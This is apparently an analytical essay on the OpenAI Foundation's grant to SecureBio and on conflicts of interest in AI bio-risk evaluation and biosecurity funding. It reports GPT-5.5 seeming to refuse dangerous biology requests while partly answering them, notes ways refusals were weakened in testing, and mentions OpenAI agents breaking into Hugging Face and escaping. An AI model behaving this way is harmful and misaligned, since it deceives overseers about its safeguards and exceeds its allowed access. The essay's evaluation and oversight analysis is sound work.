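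Other evaluators have stricter rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lets Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, charge developers for its work, but bars it from taking grants or investment from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. METR doesn't take developers' money. SecureBio's grant might technically comply with Apollo's rule, since SecureBio tests the company's models and the money came from the Foundation. But the Foundation controls the company, so the grant is harder to reconcile with the rule's purpose.

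### The incentives that remain

Kaufman doesn't expect anyone to threaten SecureBio over its evaluations. He promises that if someone did, he would say so publicly and use whatever leverage he has, up to resigning. He is more worried that the evaluators could slowly become more generous to OpenAI without being asked.

The most obvious reason this might happen is hope of renewal, since the grant covers one year of a project that will need much more money afterwards. One reader told Kaufman that a grant lasting several years would have been a real gesture of independence. Kaufman replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year, and admitted this might have been a mistake. A longer grant would postpone the next request, but it might also lead Detection to hire more people who depended on the same donor.

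The AI division might also hope for a grant of its own, since Zaremba's programme covers independent testing too. The restrictions on the Detection grant would not apply to a later one.

SecureBio has less to fear from annoying the company if the Foundation is separate from it. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, asks whether the Foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and the Foundation announced the appointment of two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both at once. The boards became slightly more separate in September 2026, after the SecureBio grant, when the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. There is no public evidence that any director has taken an interest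 in SecureBio's evaluations.

OpenAI also covered SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5, and that money supported the same division that wrote the report. Kaufman acknowledges that this ties SecureBio to OpenAI more closely than the grant does. He has a similar concern about donations from Anthropic employees, because SecureBio tests Anthropic's models too. Refusing the Foundation's money would therefore have removed only one of several conflicts of interest.

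The reader who wanted a longer grant called the fees "an actively bad situation" and said that mentioning them did not improve it. That seems a little too harsh, because disclosure lets readers treat a favourable report with more caution, though they still won't know how much to discount it.

Kaufman's biggest worry about evaluations, "by far", is that developers choose who gets access and on what terms. A group that annoys one donor can look for another, but only OpenAI can give early access to its next model. Kaufman is not closely involved in the evaluations, but his impression is that developers often allow very little time or refuse to switch off safeguards. He would like governments to make access compulsory and then set official rules on conflicts of interest. He doubts such rules would forbid the Foundation's grant, though Apollo's policy suggests that some evaluators might want them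 to.

SecureBio also has reasons not to flatter OpenAI. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it, as part of a consortium, to develop evaluations of biological threats. It already had a contract for similar work from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It could lose such contracts if officials caught it skewing its results in OpenAI's favor. But if they did not notice, regulators would be using tests that a biased evaluator had helped write.

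### What the GPT-5.5 evaluation shows

Kaufman's best evidence comes from April 2026, when the grant was at what he considers its most sensitive stage. The Foundation had spent months on it and sounded very positive, but had not given an answer. While the grant was pending, the AI division tested GPT-5.5 before release and published its concerns about the model.

SecureBio's testers had access to two versions of the model from April 2 to April 9, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. The model was the best, or one of the best, they had tested on expert-level biology questions. Three biologists also spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with it.

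They found the model's refusals "relatively robust". It usually recognised a dangerous request and steered towards something safer, although different wording could weaken a refusal. But in some of the other tests, the model declined to help, suggested a harmless-sounding alternative, and then gave information that partly answered the original request. Someone counting only refusals would have recorded these responses as successes for the safeguards.

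Kaufman describes the safeguards on these tests as illusory. The AI division used milder wording. In its opening summary, it emphasises that the model regularly redirected people to less hazardous answers, and only in the detailed results does it report that refusals sometimes contained part of the solution. But in the summary it also admits that it is unsure whether a determined user could get round the safeguards, and calls the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "a critical biosecurity consideration".

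The milder wording could reflect the drift that Kaufman fears or ordinary scientific caution. The testers had not systematically tried to break the safeguards, and in one set of tests the model refused so many requests that the testers had little to analyse. They had also worked without the filter, which might have blocked some of the bad answers in normal use.

The episode is good evidence against the suspicion that SecureBio would bury bad findings to protect a large grant. The Foundation also made the grant despite this amount of criticism. But nobody knows what the evaluators would have written if no grant had been pending. Hiding a serious weakness would have been risky because OpenAI also reports on CAISI's tests of the same model. An evaluator that wanted to please a donor would be more likely to soften its tone.

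To illustrate with invented numbers how much one report should change a reader's mind, suppose a fully independent evaluator would publish something this critical 90% of the time, and one that had started to lose its independence would do so 60% of the time. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should put the chance of independence at 60% after one such report and 69% after a second.

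SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also came out before SecureBio announced the grant. SecureBio found that OpenAI's next flagship model refused 66% of high-risk requests, compared with over 90% for the best models. This unfavorable figure appears near the end of the report, long after SecureBio predicts that its work will help OpenAI keep releasing models that reduce the danger of misuse. SecureBio closes by thanking OpenAI's staff for the chance to do the testing. It seems to want to be invited back, which fits Kaufman's view that access is a bigger problem than grants.

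SecureBio might write equally politely about everyone. One could check this by comparing how it describes equally serious weaknesses in models from developers that pay it and developers that don't.

### Could better defences weaken safeguards?

Kaufman also worries that if developers believe the project will catch an outbreak early, they may take less care over what information their models provide. He would love the world to be so well defended that the models' answers didn't matter, but developers could relax long before it is.

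He thinks this effect is real but small. The grant will help people notice an attack sooner, but it will not prevent most of the harm, and it covers only one of several routes to a biological catastrophe. Developers also have legal, moral and reputational reasons to keep their safeguards, regardless of what wastewater monitoring achieves.

The smallness of the project doesn't settle the matter, however, because a small project also has small benefits. Suppose faster detection cuts the expected harm from an attack by a share *d*, while weaker safeguards raise the chance of an attack by a share *r*. The total expected harm is then (1 + *r*) × (1 − *d*) times what it was before, so the project backfires if

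*r* > *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

If *d* is 10%, developers would have to weaken their safeguards enough to make an attack 11% more likely. If *d* is 1%, an increase of slightly over 1% would be enough. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly developers react to each improvement in outside defences. They seem unlikely to relax their safeguards because of nasal swabs in three more cities, but a working national system would give them a much better excuse.

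Kaufman also argues that if the side effects of better defences outweighed the benefits, he ought to be doing work that visibly increases risk, such as hunting for dangerous viruses, to scare other people into acting. He thinks that would be a terrible idea. His argument is a good reply to the view that defences always backfire, but it doesn't address the view that developers' reactions cancel out only part of the benefit.

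Developers could be tempted to relax no matter who paid for the detection system. If a government had given SecureBio the same $17.2 million, the system would work just as well and OpenAI would have the same reason to feel safe. This worry therefore bears on whether to build early-warning systems, but hardly on whether to take OpenAI's money for them.

The reader who objected to the fees did not share Kaufman's confidence in the pressures on OpenAI. The reader, who admitted to being unsure about some of this, called the company's approach to safety reckless and cited its support for the Illinois liability bill. The reader also doubted that OpenAI would have disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face if Hugging Face had not gone to the police. The reader argued that the grant gives OpenAI licence to develop more dangerous biological capabilities, and that people should be trying to stop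 that.

Kaufman agreed that OpenAI had been reckless and that existing pressures would not stop it from doing very dangerous work. But he asked how the grant could make things worse if OpenAI was going to push ahead as fast as possible anyway, and how turning it down would stop anything. He called the grant "a rounding error" compared with the commercial forces.

This reply fits a bit awkwardly with his original essay, which relied on legal and reputational pressure to keep safeguards in place, but it is still mostly convincing. Even a company in a hurry still has choices, such as whether to delay a launch by a week to fix a safeguard, but a grant for wastewater monitoring is unlikely to come up when it makes that decision.

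### Political cover

Kaufman's main worry about the grant is that OpenAI might use it to deflect pressure. When asked what it is doing about biological risk, the company could point to the Foundation's giving. The public loses if this lets the company avoid doing something more expensive and more effective. Kaufman asks readers not to accept the excuse, to keep pressing every frontier developer to slow down, and above all to campaign for regulation, since no developer gains by slowing down alone.

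His "rounding error" reply does little to address the concern about political cover. The grant could lead officials and journalists to put less pressure on OpenAI even if the company's own plans stayed the same. Political cover also depends on who pays, because OpenAI would get little credit for a government grant.

In another exchange, Kaufman argued that a donor interested in its image had much better options, such as paying for children to visit museums, supporting rural ambulance services or rebuilding schools after storms. Defending against engineered pandemics still seems a bit weird, and many people dismiss the threat as science fiction.

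The Foundation's behaviour gives this argument some support. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million, almost three times the size of the SecureBio grant, for 163 nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism, and illustrates the announcement with a mosaic of photographs. The biosecurity money got far less attention. It was not among the ten items on the Foundation's news page that covered August and September. A hiring post that August mentioned the Foundation's work on detecting biological threats but did not name SecureBio. At the start of October, the latest AI resilience post featured on the Foundation's home page was still Zaremba's essay from June.

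This is fairly strong evidence that the Foundation wasn't seeking public applause, but weaker evidence that it wasn't trying to influence regulators. An outbreak-detection grant addresses an official's worry about AI-designed viruses in a way that a museum ticket doesn't, and somebody can mention it in a private meeting without issuing a press release. OpenAI already argues that as models become more powerful, the people defending against biological threats need equally powerful tools. It could easily go on to argue that the Foundation's spending on defence makes restrictions on the models less urgent. Kaufman's fear will have come true if OpenAI cites the SecureBio grant when opposing a rule.

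### Should SecureBio have refused?

Some of the objections would apply even if the evaluations stayed honest. The same reader argued that the whole AI race depends on people deciding that their own next step is worthwhile, whatever wider problems it might create, and that Kaufman had reasoned the same way. Kaufman replied that the people building AI had generally thought about the larger consequences and had asked what would happen if they did not take part. He asked whether the reader thought they had answered that question wrongly or should not have asked it.

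As the reader partly conceded, a developer that builds a dangerous model needs a complicated argument that this will turn out well, whereas an early-warning system appears useful unless a complicated argument shows that it would do harm. So refusing the money should require a stronger reason than refusing to work on the model.

The reader also wanted SecureBio to open every report with a warning that AI development creates more risk than its detection work could ever prevent. Kaufman personally agrees with the warning, and gives more than half of his income to work such as advocacy for slowing or inspecting AI development. But he thinks, probably correctly, that people would stop taking SecureBio's research on influenza in wastewater seriously if each report began with a complaint about reckless AI companies.

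Kaufman's promise to resign did not persuade the reader, who said that someone with fewer scruples would replace him. But a resignation would be useful, because outsiders would learn from it that something had gone wrong. Refusing the grant would have had a downside too, since Kaufman estimates that doing without OpenAI-linked money would have delayed the work by about six months.

### How the case fits the four claims

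The predictions about recipients, timing, publicity, conditions and policy positions give a mixed picture, though on balance a favourable one.

| Test | What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of recipient | The Foundation picked an able group with unused laboratory capacity, which also tests OpenAI's models | Fits gap-filling, but also fits a donor that wants friendly testers |
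| Timing | Talks began in May 2025, and the announcement came a month after the Hugging Face break-in | Little, because the talks began long before the bad news |
| Publicity | SecureBio announced the grant and the Foundation said little | Counts against a wish for public credit |
| Conditions | The money is for Detection only, with no control over publication | Fits gap-filling and counts against the setting of evaluation norms |
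| Policies the donor supports | Zaremba wants independent evaluation of models but does not call for legislation | Unclear |

The grant gives the least support to the claim about evaluation norms, because a donor that wanted to influence SecureBio's tests would be unlikely to insist that none of its money go to the people who run them. Gap-filling best explains the choice of project and the conditions. Shaping how regulators see the risk remains a possible motive, because an excellent detection project would also draw attention to defences outside the model.

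Nearly all the evidence about the negotiations comes from Kaufman, who leads the division that got the money and so has an interest in believing that the grant is harmless. He also volunteers a good deal that hurts his case, such as the fees from OpenAI and his fear of political cover, which makes him more credible than a recipient who saw no problems. But he knows the Foundation's motives only from what its staff told him, and he reports the AI team's feelings second-hand. It would help if the evaluators gave their own account and SecureBio published the grant agreement.

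SecureBio will face a harder test when the grant runs out in 2027. In April 2026 it risked losing only money it had not yet received. By the time it asks for a renewal, Detection may depend on the Foundation to fund staff, sampling sites and a much larger supply bill, and the AI division will probably have another OpenAI model to evaluate.

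## Funding records: would anyone else have paid?

Whether developers' money fills gaps depends on what would have happened without it. Funding records don't include the grants other donors would have made, but those donors' budgets and past grants give some idea of who could have paid for the same work, and how soon.

A project can be stuck because nobody wants to pay for it, because a willing donor is taking too long, or because it has enough money but lacks something only a developer can provide, such as access to a model. Another donor could solve the first two problems but could not provide that access.

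### Who else pays for this work

Private donors spend far more on infectious disease than on engineered pandemics. An older, rough estimate put philanthropic spending on biosecurity, broadly defined, at about $1 billion a year, with a range of $780 million to $1.6 billion. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation gave about 70% of it. Most of the money went to disease surveillance, vaccines, drug resistance and research on how infections work. Only about 4%, or $40 million, went to work on the worst biological catastrophes.

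Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest private funder in that small area. In a call for proposals that closed in May 2026, it said it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year. Across all causes, it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, up from just over $1 billion the year before, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

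The call covered projects to stop a disease from spreading (such as stockpiles of protective equipment), technical safeguards and governance, policy work, and training for new people, but not outbreak detection. Coefficient had helped to pay for SecureBio's existing detection system, so it may still have been interested in the field, but a detection project seeking a very large sum in spring 2026 was not an obvious fit. Coefficient also said that people with exciting proposals "are often too slow to ask for funding", which suggests that good applications were scarcer than money, at least for the work it wanted.

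The other private funders are much smaller in this area. Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the laboratory trial of novices, concentrates on biological catastrophes. The Hewlett Foundation has begun to fund research on AI and biology.

Governments have far more money than any of these donors, but they can change priorities quickly. In May 2025 the US health department announced a programme, reportedly worth $500 million, to develop universal vaccines from chemically inactivated viruses, an old technique. That August it began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly as much. Scientists can redesign an mRNA vaccine for a new virus very quickly, so the switch probably left the country less prepared for an engineered virus.

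The administration's budget proposal for 2026 would also have cut federal wastewater monitoring from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. The proposed cut was nearly six times the SecureBio grant. The White House's new policy on buying synthetic DNA doesn't fund detection. Britain did put new money into the field in 2026, including its share of the AI Biosecurity Lab.

### What happens when one donor dominates

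Researchers in a field with one main donor tend to study what that donor cares about. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, warned in 2019 that Open Philanthropy's money was drawing experienced people towards work on extremely unlikely catastrophes and away from other biological risks. Open Philanthropy had no AI model to sell, so a donor can evidently narrow a field without a commercial motive.

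The OpenAI Foundation might help as a second large donor, but it may bring less variety than one would hope. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the two organisations have chosen many of the same areas to start with and that Coefficient tries to share notes. The head of the Foundation's life sciences programme also came from Coefficient.

Dependence on a few donors is also dangerous because one of them can disappear. In 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a new and very large source of grants for work on catastrophic risks, including pandemics. FTX collapsed that November. Nonprofits lost grants they had been counting on, and some later had to return money they had received. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments in the same area while it decided how much to raise its standards, so applicants had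 trouble with both big donors at once.

FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

### SecureBio before and after the OpenAI grant

The OpenAI Foundation's gift was unusual compared with SecureBio's earlier grants. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* lists four of those grants, and Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* dates the last to February 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and works closely with Coefficient.

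| Donor | Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Research on risks from biotechnology | November 2022 | $1.42 million over three years |
| Open Philanthropy | Early-warning project led by Jeff Kaufman | August 2023 | $0.57 million |
| Open Philanthropy | General support | November 2024 | $4 million over three years |
| Open Philanthropy | Nucleic Acid Observatory, the detection programme | February 2025 | $3.43 million |
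| OpenAI Foundation | Faster and wider detection | August 2026 | $17.2 million for one year |

The four earlier grants total $9.4 million, so the OpenAI Foundation gave 1.8 times as much for one year's work. It gave more than four times as much as the two detection grants combined. Coefficient may have given SecureBio more money after February 2025, which would narrow the difference.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether Coefficient would have paid. It had not given SecureBio anything close to $17.2 million in the grants listed, but it gave the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, so it does make grants that large to groups it likes. A $17.2 million grant would have taken at most about a sixth of its biosecurity spending for 2026, which is a lot for one project but an amount it could have afforded.

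Kaufman estimated that the project would have been delayed by six months if SecureBio had refused only money connected to OpenAI. If it had also refused money connected to the other AI companies, he thinks it would have been "extremely hard to raise funds". He mainly meant gifts from Anthropic employees, but thought Coefficient's money should probably count too. Without any of this money, SecureBio would probably have had to shrink the project drastically, or switch to work it thought less valuable to please the remaining funders.

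Under the narrower definition, then, other funding was available but slower than the Foundation's, while under the wider definition there was almost no other funding.

Kaufman did not estimate the case in between, where SecureBio turns down gifts from AI company employees but accepts Coefficient's money. That estimate might have been the most useful, since Coefficient had the funds and a record of supporting the project. The estimates he did give are guesses about negotiations that never happened. He has some reason to make the grant look necessary, though six months is a fairly modest claim if that was his aim.

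The value of having the faster system six months sooner depends on how likely an engineered outbreak is and how much harm the system would prevent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an outbreak is 1% a year, or about 0.5% over six months. If the system would prevent $100 billion of harm in such an outbreak, having it six months sooner is worth $500 million. If the annual chance is 0.1% and the system would prevent $10 billion of harm, the six months are worth $5 million, which is less than the grant. A system covering a few cities would prevent much less harm than a national one.

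If a different donor would have paid six months later, the OpenAI Foundation's grant also left that donor with $17.2 million to spend on something else. Had the other donor been Coefficient, for example, the grant may in effect have paid for six months of earlier detection plus a large quantity of masks, which Coefficient could buy with the money it kept. A critic assessing the grant would then have to look at Coefficient's next grants as well as at SecureBio's laboratory. But the OpenAI Foundation might also have spent its money on something else useful, so not all of this is a net gain.

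### Does Coefficient's money count as AI money?

Most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, but Coefficient has close ties to the companies whose models SecureBio tests. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and a non-voting observer on its board. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient.

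Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation's funding from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives, though Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

Moskovitz and Tuna have distanced themselves somewhat from Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz now says that Anthropic and every other frontier developer should slow down. But the couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who controls the shares or whether the proceeds will pay for biosecurity.

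In October 2026, Coefficient announced a stricter policy for its own investments. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, Coefficient will give any shares it receives from AI and biosecurity companies directly to a malaria charity, to keep its work on AI policy "credibly independent". This lets it invest in a useful company without wanting the company's share price to rise. The policy applies only to future equity, so it does not cover the old Anthropic stake.

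These ties differ in ways that matter for the SecureBio grant. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. Coefficient does neither. OpenAI could hardly cite a Coefficient grant as evidence of its own responsibility, so Coefficient's money would have avoided most of the political cover that worries Kaufman. Coefficient's ties would matter more when SecureBio tests Anthropic's model, Claude.

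A rule against all AI-linked money would also be difficult to apply consistently. Meta, which owns Facebook, builds advanced AI models, so a strict version would exclude the Facebook fortune that originally paid for much of the field. It seems better to ask whether a donor controls a developer or would lose money if that developer's value fell. The OpenAI Foundation meets both conditions, while an Anthropic engineer who still owns shares meets only the second.

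### The coming money from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026 could greatly change these numbers. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund. A thousandth of the founders' pledge would be $112 million, about the minimum Coefficient expected to spend on biosecurity in 2026.

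Money from Anthropic employees could not have replaced the OpenAI Foundation's grant in August, because many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Transformer reports that in December 2025 Kaufman argued that donations were worth more before the Anthropic money arrived. By that reasoning, the grant's timing was one of its main strengths, and the same grant in 2028 might fill no gap at all.

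The new wealth may not go to biosecurity. Anthropic's employees could give to many other causes, including malaria, animal welfare and political campaigns, and some may spend the money on themselves. A pledge's value also depends on the share price. In early 2026, when Anthropic's valuation was $380 billion, Transformer estimated the founders' pledge at about $38 billion. That figure roughly tripled within the year and could fall as quickly.

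Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If the shares crash, the people who check AI models lose income along with the people who build them. Biosecurity has the same problem in a slightly worse form, because a fall in share prices would not make natural outbreaks less likely. But a crash should not repeat the worst part of the FTX affair, because, as Kaufman points out, nobody would claw back gifts that employees had made from honestly earned shares.

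Evaluators that accept these gifts will face much the same questions as SecureBio. Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the sort of nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's safety policy says those reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. A reviewer that hopes for donations from Anthropic shareholders could benefit from a higher share price even if it owns no stock.

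Thousands of separate donors are safer than one in some ways, since no individual could punish a critical report by withdrawing a grant. But they may well share opinions about which groups are sensible. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt frontier development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. She may be wrong about the reason. Still, people who work at an AI company probably wouldn't give much to a campaign to stop their work, and the campaign could run short of money without any coordination among them.

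### When the developer has more than money

Microsoft contributed research and technical help to synthesis screening rather than a large grant. In October 2025 its researchers reported in *Science* that the software DNA sellers use to check orders could miss some harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Before publishing, they worked privately with sellers and software makers to improve the screening.

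Microsoft gave the sensitive data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva-based nonprofit that grew out of NTI. Releasing everything publicly would have helped attackers, but other scientists needed access to check the work. Researchers apply to IBBIS for the data, and it checks who they are and what they need it for. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system.

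A philanthropy could have paid for IBBIS to look after the data, but it could not have done the research. Microsoft already employed people who understood both AI and protein design, and they could spend many months on work that earned the company nothing directly. Microsoft was also large and well known enough to bring competing sellers into a confidential project.

The researchers used openly available protein design tools, so a good university group might have found the same weakness without Microsoft, and perhaps someone eventually would have. But it matters a lot who finds such a weakness first and whom they tell. The gap in this case was probably a lack of time and skilled staff more than a lack of secret technology.

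The project also fits the suspicion that developers prefer safeguards outside the model, since the sellers made most of the fixes. But the finding was awkward for the AI industry because it was evidence that AI design tools can defeat an existing defence. Another advantage of Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS is that an endowment does not need renewing, so IBBIS can turn down a request from Microsoft's allies or approve one from its critics without worrying about next year's funding for this service.

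Access to GPT-Rosalind is a clearer example of something that money alone cannot buy. It is scarce because OpenAI restricts the model, for good reasons, but it would be odd to give a company full credit for filling a gap that exists because of its own product. A group that only needs a capable biology model may also be able to use someone else's.

### Independent money for evaluation science

Research on AI's biological risks doesn't always need a developer's money. In September 2026, the Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to Stephen Turner and his colleagues at the University of Virginia to find out how well benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model. The UVA School of Data Science quotes Turner as saying that companies, governments and funders base their decisions largely on those scores.

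The researchers plan to recruit about 150 students, mostly in the later years of a biology degree or the first year of graduate school. They will randomly assign each student to use either a frontier AI model or a web search to write or correct laboratory instructions. Scientists at a separate company, Signature Science, who won't know which group wrote the instructions, will score them and then try to follow them in a laboratory. The experiments will use only harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

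This design should complement the industry-supported trial of novices, in which participants did their own laboratory work. A novice with excellent instructions may still fail because of poor laboratory technique. Having professionals carry out the instructions separates the quality of the advice from the skill of the person who asked for it. The students also know some biology, so the results may be more informative about partly trained people, whom the developers' shared threshold mostly leaves out.

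The team will also test whether it can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without spoiling the model's usefulness. Both parts of the project seem feasible with models that outsiders can already get.

Hewlett's grant weakens the argument that only developers will pay for such studies. It is a fifth the size of the SecureBio grant, but it will pay for about as many participants as the industry-supported trial had. But even with independent funding, the researchers would still have to ask the developer if they wanted to test an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off.

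### Could a levy or a public fund do the same?

A government could make developers pay for biosecurity through a levy. A hypothetical 0.1% levy on companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, enough for nearly six grants like SecureBio's. Most of the worries about positioning would disappear, because developers would earn no gratitude for paying a tax and couldn't choose the recipients.

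| Problem | Example | Could another private donor help? | Could a levy or public fund help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money | A detection system covering a whole country | Probably not for long, given the cost | Yes, and it is the natural way to pay |
| Slow money | SecureBio's three-day target | Yes, if it decides quickly | Only if the fund already exists and moves fast |
| No model access | Tests of an unreleased model without safeguards | No | Only if the law also requires access |

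Levies do not remove all of the industry's influence. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. No company can pick its reviewer or withhold its fee after a decision against it. But Congress has to renew the system every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal, which gives the companies a regular chance to ask for what they want. A levy on AI developers would be better protected from this influence if the law made it permanent and an independent board spent the money.

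Speed is the best argument for private donors. Berger told Smith there is "a huge space for philanthropy" to pay for public goods before governments are ready to regulate. He thinks Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's escaped agents, clearly would not exist without such support. He also notes that official AI institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that regulators could later hire experts trained with philanthropic money.

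This last benefit raises a concern when the donor is a developer. If its grants train the experts whom a regulator later hires, the developer may influence how officials think about risk without asking them for anything. Coefficient could gain the same influence, but it doesn't have a product waiting for approval.

Public money is not especially reliable either. The American government wound down its mRNA projects for reasons unrelated to AI developers, and the companies holding those contracts learned that government funding can end as abruptly as a cryptocurrency exchange's. Replacing every private donor with one public fund would therefore be risky. Britain's laboratory combines public cash with companies' credits, but that leaves it dependent on both.

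### Do developers attract other funders or replace them?

A grant can attract other donors by showing that a project works, and SecureBio hopes the OpenAI Foundation's grant will do this. Other donors can also stop giving after a grant if they decide that somebody else is now dealing with the problem.

If a $17.2 million grant persuades others to add $5 million but leads one existing donor to withdraw $8 million, the project gains $14.2 million. Biosecurity as a whole gains $22.2 million if the departing donor spends its $8 million on protective equipment, but only $14.2 million if the donor is a government that uses the money to cut taxes. We should therefore worry much less about Coefficient moving on to another biological threat than about a health ministry closing its monitoring programme.

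The best-known cases in which other funders joined OpenAI are investments in startups. TechInformed reports that Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures also invested in the $15 million round that OpenAI led for Red Queen Bio, and PYMNTS lists Lux Capital and Founders Fund alongside OpenAI's fund as investors in Valthos. OpenAI's name may have helped to attract them, but venture investors look for promising companies anyway, and some of these might have invested more without OpenAI. They also expect to make money, so their interest in a company that designs medicines does not suggest that anyone will pay for nationwide wastewater monitoring, which has no obvious customer except the state.

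There is even less evidence of donors leaving. Coefficient left detection off its spring 2026 list, but the list came out before SecureBio announced its grant. Coefficient and OpenAI share information, so Coefficient could have been making room for OpenAI, but it could also have had many other reasons, including a belief that protective equipment would save more lives. The proposed cut to American wastewater monitoring doesn't look like a response to the grant either, because the administration proposed it in 2025, more than a year earlier.

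The OpenAI Foundation could help show whether others would pay by offering to renew part of SecureBio's grant as matching money, with each matching dollar depending on one from a government or an unconnected donor. This would encourage others to contribute and make SecureBio less dependent on the Foundation. But if other donors didn't come forward, SecureBio would be in serious trouble unless the Foundation paid the full amount anyway.
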